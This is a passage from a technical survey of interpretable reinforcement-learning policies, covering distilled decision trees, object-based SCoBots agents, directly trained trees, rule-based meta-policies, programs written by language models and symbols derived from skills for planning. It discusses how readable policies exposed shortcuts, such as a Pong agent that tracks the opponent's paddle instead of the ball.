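Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly so that a computer could prove properties of them. For a toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. A logic solver then found a case in which the tree could lose: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers added one node at the top of the tree with a safer action and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't have this flaw, but the researchers had no way to check whether it had others. Such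 a proof needs an exact model of the game, which they had for the toy version but not for Atari Pong.

A decision tree that a computer can check may still be too big for a person to understand. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes. Anyone can trace a single decision through it, but nobody could do the whole computation unaided, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, recall an early chess program that explained itself fully with a decision tree so complex that chess experts had difficulty understanding it. VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for the performance they reach, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). And if no tree of reasonable size can imitate the expert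 well, the distilled policy performs poorly, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes.

### SCoBots: objects, then relations, then a tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put a distilled tree on top of a concept bottleneck. Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), process each game frame in three steps:

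$$s_t \xrightarrow{\ \omega\ } \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ } \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\ \rho\ } a_t$$

The object detector $\omega$ turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects, $\Omega_t$. Each object has a class (such as "ball"), a current and previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ then computes $\Gamma_t$ from these objects. $\Gamma_t$ contains quantities like the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one. The functions in $\mu$ are fixed rather than learned, so a person can recalculate any relation from the object list. Finally, the action selector $\rho$ picks an action. During training $\rho$ is a small neural network that learns from reward, and VIPER then distils it into a tree.

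In Skiing, the player has to pass between pairs of flags. For one decision, the detector finds the skier and the left flag, and the relation extractor subtracts their horizontal positions. The tree then outputs "right" because the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right of the skier. A person can check the positions against the picture, redo the subtraction and judge whether the rule makes sense for a skier.

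Before training an agent, a person can also remove objects, properties, relations or useless actions, and add extra rewards written in terms of the relations. Delfosse and colleagues call agents with such changes "guided". The table gives average scores over three training runs on nine Atari games. The deep agent is a standard neural network that learns from pixels.

| Game | SCoBots, guided | SCoBots, unguided | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
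|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 23 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 0 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

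Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with deep agents on every game. This is roughly right, although guidance made the Boxing agent clearly worse than the deep one. The comparison also favors SCoBots, because they received object positions read from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to learn from images. The deep agents were also weak, having trained for only 20 million frames on a version of the games that randomly repeats some actions. On the older version without these repeats, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo. The table is therefore good evidence that a policy built from objects and relations can learn these games, but weaker evidence that using such a policy doesn't reduce performance.

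### What the Pong tree gave away

The unguided Pong agent won comfortably, but in the tree decision that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. They found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a slight delay, so the two heights have a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which probably makes the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide to where the ball is.

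To test this interpretation, they made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. SCoBots and deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Hiding the opponent did not make the game harder, since watching the ball would give an agent all the information it needed.

Nobody had noticed the problem in deep agents before, partly because the usual way of inspecting them hid it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, marked the ball and both paddles, which a person would take as a sign that the agent was attending to the right things. But these maps show only where the network is sensitive, not whether it has learned to meet the ball or to copy the opponent.

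The researchers fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent without it. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree also suggests that an agent can play well without information about the opponent, since the tree achieved a perfect score without the opponent's paddle among its inputs.

This is the best example of why the whole policy should be readable. A concept bottleneck with a neural network on top would have output the same correct positions without revealing the shortcut. With the tree, researchers could see the shortcut if they looked at the right branch and knew enough about Pong to find it strange, but the tree didn't prevent it.

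### Rewards written in terms of objects

The other two corrections concern the games' rewards. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving along each floor toward the next climb and for moving up. The guided agents then completed the level every time, while the deep and unguided agents collected points without completing it.

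In Skiing, the game gives the reward for the flags only at the end of the run, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to work out which turns earned it. A first fix rewarded the agent for its position relative to the two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. When a reward for speed was added, the agent skied properly, and its score was about 83% of the way from the random-play score to the human score.

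These cases show that named objects make it easy to write down what the designer wants and also, as with the stationary skier, to write down the wrong thing. They provide less evidence about trees, because designers could give the same extra rewards to a neural network if something supplied the object positions during training. Pong is the only one of the three cases where the repair depended on finding out what the policy was using.

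### What the object list has to contain

SCoBots depend heavily on the steps that come before the tree. The main experiments used a nearly perfect object extractor, OCAtari, which reads object positions from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents with simulated errors, in which the detector missed 5% of objects and positions were off by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. But those agents used the neural action selector, so the test doesn't show how well the trees work with bad detections.

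Some information is awkward to express as a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player needs to know which corridors connect, and the positions of the ghosts and dots don't provide this. Delfosse and colleagues give mazes as a case that would need other kinds of concept.

The trees also need the relations to be computed for them. Without the relation extractor, they did worse on six of the nine games, while the neural version did worse on only one. This is because a network can subtract one position from another internally, but a tree node only compares a single number with a threshold, so it can't compare the skier's position with the flag's. To approximate "the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right", the tree would need many separate comparisons for different positions of the skier. The choice of relations therefore greatly affects how short and readable the tree can be.

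### Altered games as a test

The invisible opponent became the model for a larger set of tests. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in over 200 ways, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars have stopped. In a version of Kangaroo, nothing attacks the player. If an agent does worse on an easier game, it must have relied on something that the change removed and the task did not require.

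About 130 people each practiced one original game, then played both it and an altered version. They improved on 13 of the 15 games, whereas the deep agents, which had trained only on the originals, lost much of their performance on most of them. Even IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost over half its performance on ten of the fifteen, although its average over a wider set of altered games was still above that of human experts.

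SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, at 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the fifteen games. Much of this robustness comes from the object list, because a policy that receives positions is unaffected by colour changes that break a policy working from pixels. When the alteration changed the gameplay, the performance of object-based agents also fell sharply in most cases. Readable policies can therefore contain many shortcuts, and a person has to find them by reading the tree or by testing.

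*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly, which allows deeper changes such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Standard deep agents again did worse on most altered versions, including simplified ones. The paper also warns that some alterations change the goal or the best strategy, so a drop in performance on those is weak evidence of whether the agent had learned the original game properly.

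### Trees trained directly by reward

Distillation leaves a gap between the policy that learned from reward and the one that people read. Roth and colleagues (2019) avoided this gap by growing a tree during learning, adding a branch only when the expected increase in reward was large enough. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains a whole tree with the same algorithms that train neural networks.

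Each node in SYMPOL compares one feature $s_i$ with a threshold $\tau$ by rounding a smooth function:

$$\text{split}(s) = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - \tau)}} \right\rceil$$

With a threshold of 15 and a distance of 20, the fraction is 0.993, which rounds to 1. With a distance of 12, it is 0.047, which rounds to 0. The tree always acts on the rounded values, so it is an ordinary decision tree throughout. To adjust the thresholds, the algorithm ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth curve, which gives a direction for small improvements that the rounded tree alone would lack. A separate neural network estimates state values during training but is not used to choose actions afterwards.

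SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, while a comparison group of distilled trees averaged nearly 300. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, SYMPOL scored −323, a distilled tree from that group scored −854, and a neural network scored −191. In DoorKey, SYMPOL and the network scored about the same. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL scored −57 and the network scored 241, so a small tree can still perform worse than a network even when it is trained directly.

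Marton and colleagues also found a mistaken strategy by reading a tree. In DistShift, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to get past lava to a goal that is always in the top right corner. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree contained nothing about looking for the goal. The agent kept an empty square on its left, which amounted to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. The researchers predicted that this strategy would fail if the layout changed, and the agent got stuck when the goal and lava were in random places. After they retrained it on random layouts, the new tree contained comparisons for finding the goal, and the agent succeeded. Neural policies failed on the changed layouts in the same way, but the researchers could not have read those policies to find the problem beforehand.

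### Short rules above neural skills

Policies written as rules over primitive actions tend to need many rules. NUDGE, a method that learns logic rules over objects, needs 16 rules with 46 predicates for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) calculate that one decision takes an average of 23.56 checks.

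Their own system, NEXUS, applies rules only to the choice between high-level actions, which they call skills. The complete rule set for Seaquest, in order of priority, is short:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. If an enemy is close, fight.
3. If a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

A decision in NEXUS takes three checks, but the comparison with NUDGE is uneven because this count leaves out NEXUS's skills, which are neural networks. Emunds and colleagues say that a person can read why the agent is surfacing and what reward that skill was trained on, but not how it steers. NEXUS keeps its rules short by giving up a fully readable policy.

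The rules did help on altered games. When the researchers removed all the enemies from Seaquest, the versions of NEXUS with rules improved, because the rules seldom select fighting when no enemies are nearby and there is something better to do. In Kangaroo without threats, the version with fixed rules lost some performance. A language model drafted the rules and the skills' rewards from the game's manual, and people then had to check them and adjust thresholds, such as the distance at which "an enemy is close" becomes true.

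Another version of NEXUS lets several rules apply at once and uses a learned value function to choose among the skills they permit. This removes the need to write a rule for every conflict, such as low oxygen with a diver just ahead, but makes the final choice only partly readable.

Other mixed systems use rules mainly to help a network learn. The DoorKey rule about matching colours, for example, biases a neural learner towards promising actions. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does something similar with another learning algorithm. A person can read the rules in such systems, but a network still influences the action and may have learned to do something else. By contrast, *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) uses networks to turn Atari images into symbols and then learns the policy as probabilistic rules. It imitates an expert's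 play and uses records of where people looked on the screen as extra information during training.

### Programs written by language models

Until recently, programmatic policies stayed small because searching for a good program was slow. Language models have changed this because they can write a plausible program immediately and revise it based on how it performs. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), *Code as Policies* (2023) used a language model to write Python programs that combined a robot's basic movements. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) used a language model to repeatedly improve Python programs that played Atari games. These programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and needed far less play.

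In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes the structure of the controller, and numerical optimisation can set its parameters. On six Atari games, the resulting programs scored higher than a language model choosing each action directly. They also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, after 100,000 steps of training. That is very little training for PPO, so the comparison reflects how quickly the methods learn, not the best score either can reach.

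Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the environment's source code. The agent read how actions change the state and what earns reward, wrote a policy as a program, and revised it after trial runs or by comparing it with recorded play. The finished program runs without the language model. Across tasks that included MiniGrid, simulated control and team battles in StarCraft, such programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and for some tasks the agent needed no trial runs.

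This approach produces a readable policy without going through a neural expert. People read the same program that chooses the actions, and it can use relations and intermediate steps that would take hundreds of nodes in a tree. Like a tree, it can grow too long to follow, and reading it takes some knowledge of programming. Zhang and colleagues found that access to the environment's source code made the programs better, but such code exists only for games and simulators, not for a robot's physical surroundings. If the input is a camera image, another component, usually still a neural network, must first find the objects that the program works on.

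## State symbols derived from what the agent can do

People, or language models in their place, chose nearly everything that the agents in the last two sections could take into account, including the twelve DoorKey concepts, the objects in Pong and the relations between those objects. People reviewing such a list have no test of whether it is complete. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) proposed a test. A state symbol is worth having if the agent needs it to work out whether a plan can be carried out. A plan is a sequence of the agent's own high-level actions, so those actions determine which symbols the agent needs.

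Their opening example is close to DoorKey. A robot has to get a key and open a lock, first in a small grid, then in a much larger grid, and then in a real room with real sensors and motors. If the robot plans in primitive actions, each version is harder than the one before. Suppose instead that it has four skills (the usual word in robotics for options an agent already has): approach the key, approach the lock, pick up the key, and use it. All three versions then become the same problem, and four yes-or-no facts are enough to describe it: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. The description is short enough to read because the skills handle the pixels and the motors.

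Konidaris and colleagues contrast this "skill-up" approach with the usual "symbol-down" one, in which a designer writes the vocabulary by intuition and then tries to connect it to a machine whose sensors and limbs are very different from a person's. Engineers can test a skill by running it, but they have no comparable test for a hand-written vocabulary.

### What a planner has to know

In this theory, a symbol is a name for a set of detailed states, together with a test the agent can run to check whether its current state is in the set. For example, `AtTable13` names all the states in which the robot is at a particular table. The link between the name and those states is the symbol's grounding.

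Suppose the agent could be in any state of a set $Z$ and wants to run option $o_1$ followed by option $o_2$. It can be certain of running $o_1$ only if all of $Z$ lies inside $I_{o_1}$, the set of states in which $o_1$ may start. Running an option $o$ from $Z$ then takes the agent to some state in the option's image:

$$\mathrm{Im}(Z, o) = \{\, s' \mid P(s' \mid s, o) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in Z \,\}$$

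The agent can be certain of running $o_2$ only if this whole image lies inside $I_{o_2}$. For a plan of $n$ options, let $Z_0 = Z$ and $Z_j = \mathrm{Im}(Z_{j-1}, o_j)$. The plan is feasible exactly when

$$Z_{j-1} \subseteq I_{o_j} \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, n$$

The test involves only the start set, the initiation sets and the images, so symbols that can express these are sufficient to judge any plan. They are also necessary because the condition is an "if and only if", which means any other correct test has to draw the same distinctions. A goal needs no special treatment because it can count as an option that may run only in the goal states. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez published this result in 2014 in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, arguing that it "eliminates the symbol design problem".

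The images are hard to describe with symbols because an option might send every start state to a different end state, and then no short list of symbols could describe where it leads. The method therefore relies on options that start from many states and end in few. If an option's possible end states are the same wherever it starts, a single symbol for that "effect set" can replace all its images. Konidaris and colleagues call this the strong subgoal condition. Under the weak version, the end state may depend on the start state, provided the difference never affects which options can run next. Some options meet neither condition until they are split. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" leads to many different rooms, but splitting it into one option per door gives each option a predictable result.

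### The symbols for DoorKey

The small DoorKey grid from the first section has three options. If we count the agent's square and direction and assume that it never drops the key, the sets are small enough to list.

| Option | States where it may start | States where it may end |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 28: key on the floor, door shut | 2: agent has the key and is at (1, 3) facing down or at (2, 4) facing left |
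| Open the door | 32: agent has the key, door shut | 1: door open, agent at (2, 2) facing right |
| Go to the goal | 48: door open, agent not yet at the goal | 1: agent at the goal, facing down |

The agent confirms that the plan "fetch, open, go" is feasible by checking that its start state is among the 28 from which it can fetch, that both end states of fetching are among the 32 from which it can open the door, and that the end state of opening is among the 48 from which it can go. A plan that begins with "open the door" fails the first check because the start state is not among the 32.

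"Fetch the key" meets only the weak condition, because the side of the key where the agent ends up depends on where it started. The plan still works because "open the door" can start from either place. Of the nine ordered pairs of options, only two can run in succession: fetch then open, and open then go. Once the agent has stored those two facts, it can plan without looking at the detailed states again.

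The initiation sets match three of the four abstract states defined by hand in the first section, and the fourth, being at the goal, is where the last option ends. For a reader, the theory's greatest strength is that it produces the vocabulary a person would choose, without anyone specifying that keys and doors matter.

Real environments contain many things that an option leaves alone, and a separate symbol for every combination would soon be unmanageable. Konidaris and colleagues therefore group the state variables into factors, each containing the variables that the same options change. In DoorKey there are three. All three options change the agent's position and direction, only fetching changes the key's location, and only opening changes the door. The procedure makes separate symbols for each factor and assembles them into operators, which are symbolic descriptions of what must hold before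 an action and what changes after it. With readable names added, one of them would look like this:

```
open the door
  requires:     agent-has-key, door-locked
  makes true:   door-open, agent-facing-door
  makes false:  door-locked, agent-beside-key-square
```

An ordinary planning program can search over such operators, which is why the output uses PDDL, a standard language for planning problems.

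Different skills would give different symbols for the same grid. With the four skills of the opening example, the agent must approach the key before it can pick it up, so it needs a symbol for being next to the key. In the three-option version, "fetch the key" includes the approach, so no later option depends on whether the agent is next to the key. Konidaris and colleagues make the same point with a robot in a room. If its skills take it to the middle of a wall, it needs symbols like `AtLeftWall`, but if they take it along the wall to the next corner, it needs `LowerLeftCorner`.

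### Learning the symbols by trying the skills

A person can work out the DoorKey sets on paper, but a robot has to learn such sets by running its skills and recording where each one could start and where it stopped.

Exact sets turned out to be too brittle when the agent had to learn them. In a simulated playroom, an agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker among buttons, a bell and a ball, and the hardest task is to make a toy monkey cry out. With manually defined sets, the method reduced 33 continuous numbers to 20 symbols, and a standard planner found the 13-step solution in under 3 milliseconds. The researchers then had the agent learn the sets from thousands of examples. Moving the hand to a button leaves it within 0.05 units, exactly the limit for pressing the button. But in one learned initiation set, part of that limit had shrunk to about 0.046. An effect set that still reaches 0.05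 does not fit inside it, so the planner would reject a plan that works.

The remedy was to let symbols name probability distributions instead of sets. A plan then has a probability of success, which is the product of the chances that each option can run when its turn comes:

$$P(\text{plan succeeds}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \int P(s \in I_{o_j})\, Z_{j-1}(s)\, ds$$

Here $Z_{j-1}$ is the distribution over states that the agent expects after $j-1$ options. If the DoorKey agent failed to fetch the key one time in twenty, "open the door" could run with probability 0.95, and so could the whole plan if nothing else could go wrong. A slightly misplaced boundary now lowers the estimated probability a little instead of ruling the plan out.

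With this version, an agent learned the Treasure Game, a platform game with ladders, handles, doors, a key and a lock. It ran 4,000 options, each chosen at random from a set of nine, and derived 30 symbols and 345 operators. Fetching the treasure and returning home takes at least 42 options, or about 3,800 primitive actions. The planner solved this task in 0.18 seconds.

The researchers also tested a real two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It received depth images, its position and its joint angles, compressed to 30 numbers. After 167 skill executions, it had 12 operators and could plan in about 5 milliseconds. Asked to move the bottle to the cupboard, it opened the cooler but left the bottle there. It drove to the cupboard, turned off a light that dazzled its camera, opened the cupboard door and then went back for the bottle. That order is correct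 because the robot can't open a door with the bottle in its gripper and can't reach the light switch once the cupboard is open. These constraints follow from the layout of the room and the robot's body, and the learned operators captured them even though nobody had programmed them into the skills.

The researchers had chosen those 167 executions by hand to cover the different situations, since every trial on a physical robot takes time. *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (Andersen and Konidaris, 2017) automated the choice. Its agent keeps a probability distribution over possible symbolic models and picks the options it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In the Treasure Game and a game inspired by Asteroids, the agent needed less data than random or greedy exploration.

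### From skills to symbols and back again

If skills determine symbols, an agent that gains new skills needs new symbols. Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, describes a procedure in which the agent acquires skills and derives symbols for them, which gives it a smaller planning problem. The agent then looks for useful skills in that smaller problem, derives symbols for those, and repeats the process.

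His example is a robot that moves an apple between two boxes. It begins with five skills, including "pregrasp", which closes the gripper loosely around the apple, and "grasp". The first set of symbols must record whether the apple is pregrasped. Because grasp always follows pregrasp, the robot then merges them into "grab apple", and the symbol for being pregrasped disappears. The top level has only one skill, "swap apple", and two symbols, "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2".

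A taxi task shows what the new states contribute beyond the new skills. A taxi carries a passenger between four depots on a five-by-five grid. The original problem has 650 states. With skills for driving to each depot, it has 20, and with skills for delivering the passenger to each depot, it has four, one for each place the passenger can be. Konidaris designed the skills by hand and measured how long three requests took, in milliseconds.

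| Request | New skills and new states | New skills, original states | Primitive actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger to the red depot | under 1 | 770 | 1,423 |
| The same, with the taxi ending at the yellow depot | 11 | 1,011 | 1,767 |
| Leave the passenger at a square that is not a depot | 1,343 | 1,174 | 1,315 |

Skills alone cut the time for the first request by about half, and changing the states as well made it more than a thousand times shorter. But on the third request, the agent wasted time checking the upper levels, which only contain states where the passenger is at a depot, and had to go back to the original 650 states.

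The same process removes detail that a reader may want. In DoorKey, "open the door" always follows "fetch the key". If the agent merged them into "get the door open", no option would need a symbol for holding the key. This would not hurt planning, but a person following the log could no longer see whether the agent had picked up the key. Each state in the hierarchy stands for a set of states one level down, so they could still find out if they knew which level to look at.

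Skills can also be derived from symbols. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) starts with human-supplied predicates, such as `HandEmpty(robot)` and `Grasped(robot, stick)`, and learns from demonstrations a skill that leads from one to the other. The skill therefore begins and ends in states that people can already describe. Other systems start without human-supplied predicates. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) connects the symbol procedure to GRAIL, a robot architecture that finds its own goals and learns skills for them. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns symbols from raw demonstrations and then uses them to learn skills, so people supply neither directly.

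### Enough for a planner, not always for a reader

The theory doesn't require symbols to match human ideas. The operators from the bottle experiment refer to `symbol0`, `symbol1` and so on. To interpret them, Konidaris and colleagues drew 200 sample states for each symbol, averaged them into a picture and judged for themselves what it showed. The picture for `symbol5` is a slightly blurred view of the cupboard with its door open. Most of their interpretations look convincing, but the experiment had no independent readers to check them.

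Some of the symbols also divide up the world differently from how a person would. The robot has a symbol for the bottle being in the cooler but none for its being in the cupboard. The operator for picking the bottle up from the cupboard instead requires that the robot's arms be stowed, which implies empty grippers, and that the cooler contain no bottle. Since there is only one bottle, and it can only be in the cooler, the cupboard or a gripper, these conditions imply that it is in the cupboard. A person reading the symbols has to work this out by elimination, and the inference would fail if somebody added a second bottle or removed the only one.

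Learned operators can be easy to read but false. One gives a roughly 4% chance that driving from the cooler to the cupboard flips the light switch. This never happened, and the entry came from an error in compressing one depth image. Many of the 345 Treasure Game operators describe positions that the player can't reach, some inside solid blocks. Such operators do little harm to a planner that never gets to those states, but they would mislead, or at least slow down, someone reading the list to learn how the game works.

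These are not failures by the method's own standard. Andersen and Konidaris judge a symbolic model by how accurately it predicts whether plans will succeed, not by how understandable it is. Konidaris and colleagues consider it natural for an agent's symbols to reflect the demands of control. The symbols are as readable as they are largely because people designed the skills, and they would be strange if the skills were. For example, a robot with skills called "open the cupboard" and "go to the cooler" will need symbols for whether the cupboard is open and whether the robot is at the cooler.

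For some skills, there may be no list of symbols to read. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) prove that a finite set of abstract states can reproduce exactly where each option will take the agent only if the options meet the strong subgoal condition. Otherwise the abstract state has to be continuous, like the short vectors of numbers their agents learned for simulated mazes and a pinball game. The weak condition can still be enough to decide whether a plan will run, so discrete symbols remain useful in many cases where they can't predict everything. But a designer who wants a readable state has a reason to prefer skills that end in a few predictable places.

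Symbols learned directly from images also lack names. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris describe a method by Asai and colleagues (2022) that uses a discrete autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code of discrete values and learns by rebuilding the image from that code. A planner then uses the values as symbols, but learning to rebuild images does not give them names. STRIPS-WM (2026) also learns propositional symbols from images. A propositional symbol is a single yes-or-no variable with no slot for an object, so three doors need three unrelated symbols, and a person has to work out separately what each one means.

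### Asking a vision-language model for the words

A vision-language model can propose a predicate in words and then judge from an image whether it is true. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, including Konidaris, 2025) combines this ability with the older idea that skills should determine the vocabulary. The system receives a robot's skills, the types of object they apply to, and camera images. It starts with no predicates or operators, and it can observe whether a skill succeeded but not why. The experiments use OpenAI's GPT-5 as the vision-language model.

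SkillWrapper repeats three steps. In the first, GPT-5 suggests sequences of skills to try. The system scores each sequence on whether it should produce a useful mix of successes and failures and whether it covers pairs of skills the robot has seldom run one after the other. The robot then carries out one of the highest-scoring sequences.

The second step looks for results that the current vocabulary cannot explain. Suppose the DoorKey agent has tried "open the door" once with the key and once without. With no predicates, the planner cannot distinguish the two situations and predicts that both attempts will succeed. SkillWrapper prompts GPT-5 with the pair to propose a predicate that separates them, such as `Holding(agent, key)`. GPT-5 then labels the predicate true or false in each recorded image. The system keeps the predicate only if operators that include it explain enough of all the recorded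 attempts, so a predicate that fits only the original pair is likely to be dropped. A similar check looks for successes and failures whose effects the vocabulary can't distinguish.

The last step builds the operators. The system groups successful runs of a skill by what changed, and each group becomes one operator. Its preconditions are the predicates that were true before every run in the group:

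$$\mathrm{Pre}_a = \bigcap_{i} s_i^{\uparrow}$$

where $s_i^{\uparrow}$ is the set of predicates true at the start of run $i$, with the particular objects replaced by variables. Only predicates that involve the objects the skill acts on are kept. A consequence for readers is that early operators can contain irrelevant conditions. If the cup happened to be upright every time the robot picked it up, "upright" stays in the list until the robot succeeds with a cup on its side.

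Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved all the contrasting pairs, the model agrees with every recorded attempt. They also prove that its error on new attempts shrinks towards zero as the robot gathers more data, provided GPT-5's true-or-false answers are correct. The second result is of little practical help because its bound grows with the number of possible symbolic models. By their count, ten predicates relating up to two of five objects allow about $10^{119}$ operators for one skill. The experiments are better evidence of what the system can do with data from a few sessions.

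The main experiment uses Robotouille, a simulated kitchen with six objects and five skills. There are 20 easy problems that need up to 7 steps, 20 hard ones that need up to 15, and 10 impossible ones where the correct answer is that no plan exists. The table gives the percentage answered correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
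| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the scoring of skill sequences | 76 | 24 | 80 |
| The simulator's own predicates, with none added | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| A model that picks each next action directly | 46 | 14 | 20 |
| Predicates proposed in batches from all the images | 23 | 2 | 63 |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen skills | 4 | 0 | 100 |

The row for the simulator's own predicates is the most relevant here. Those predicates describe every state of the kitchen completely, and the method that used them also knew their true values, while SkillWrapper relied on GPT-5's judgement of images. SkillWrapper still solved nearly twice as many hard problems, which suggests that a complete description of the world is not necessarily the best one for planning, as the skill-up theory would predict. However, the size of the gap is uncertain because results with the simulator's predicates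 varied widely between runs.

The batch row shows how much the contrasting pairs matter. When asked for useful predicates without seeing these pairs, the same language model produced ones that were nearly useless for hard problems. The last column can be misleading, because a system that has learned almost nothing finds no plans and so gets every impossible problem right, as random exploration did.

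SkillWrapper learned in three small settings on a real robot arm with five skills and five objects. It solved 77% of the test problems there, compared with 67% for expert-written operators. With only five problems and three runs, the two results are about equal. SkillWrapper rejected two thirds of the impossible problems, so its operators still allowed some plans that could not work.

The robot experiments show that a symbol can be worth having even if no later skill depends on it. Most of SkillWrapper's predicates arose from preconditions. But no other skill depended on whether the robot had spread the peanut butter, so preconditions alone would never have produced a predicate for it, even though spreading it could be the entire goal of the task. The check on effects produced that predicate. The older theory handles such cases through effect symbols and by treating the goal as an option.

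Related systems start with more help from people. According to Yang and colleagues, VisualPredicator (Liang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write predicates as Python code, while Pix2Pred (Athalye and colleagues, 2026) obtains a pool of candidate predicates and searches for a subset that works well. Both need some predicates at the start, such as those that define the goal. VisualPredicator also needs partly written operators, as does a 2026 method by Liang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues therefore did not compare success rates with these systems directly, and the batch method in the table is their closest adaptation of Pix2Pred. The extra input also has an advantage for someone who wants a readable agent, because a person wrote at least the starting predicates and presumably understands them.

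Names from a language model are an improvement on `symbol5`. They are also more closely connected to the planner's behaviour than captions added afterwards, because SkillWrapper decides whether `Holding(agent, key)` is true by asking GPT-5 about those words. The name fits if GPT-5 applies the words as a person would, but the selection step doesn't check this. It selects predicates that separate successes from failures, and a badly named predicate can do that as well as a good one. If GPT-5 proposed "the cup is clean" and its answers happened to follow whether the cup was within reach, SkillWrapper would keep the predicate, and every plan that relied on it would have a misleading explanation.

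Yang and colleagues call their representations human-interpretable, but their main results measure whether the plans work. They separately evaluate how accurately vision-language models classify the predicates, including with unfamiliar objects and changed lighting. That comes closer to checking whether the predicates' names fit, but it doesn't test whether a person who reads the operators could predict what the robot does.

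## High-level actions a person would recognise

The symbols in the previous section were readable largely because people had designed and named the skills behind them. Designers can use this by letting the agent choose among a few actions that people already have words for.

In the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs down to fetch a key and then returns to open a door. Even perfect play takes more than 200 primitive actions, and hardly anyone could follow a log of them. In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained an agent whose log for the same room has seven entries, such as "from the lower left ladder to the key" and "from the middle platform to the right door". A person reading this log can see what the agent is trying to do and what should come next, and would notice if it headed for the door without the key. Lyu and colleagues also argue that such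 a log resembles how people play, citing research which suggests that people plan in video games by thinking about objects and what happens to them.

### How a two-level agent runs

The upper level of such an agent uses the current state to pick one of the options that may start there. The lower level then runs that option's policy, one primitive action at a time, until the stopping condition is met. The upper level chooses again only after the option stops.

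For learning, the upper level treats the whole run as a single decision. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and lasts $k$ steps, its value under the best later choices is

$$Q^{*}(s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q^{*}(s_{t+k}, o')\right]$$

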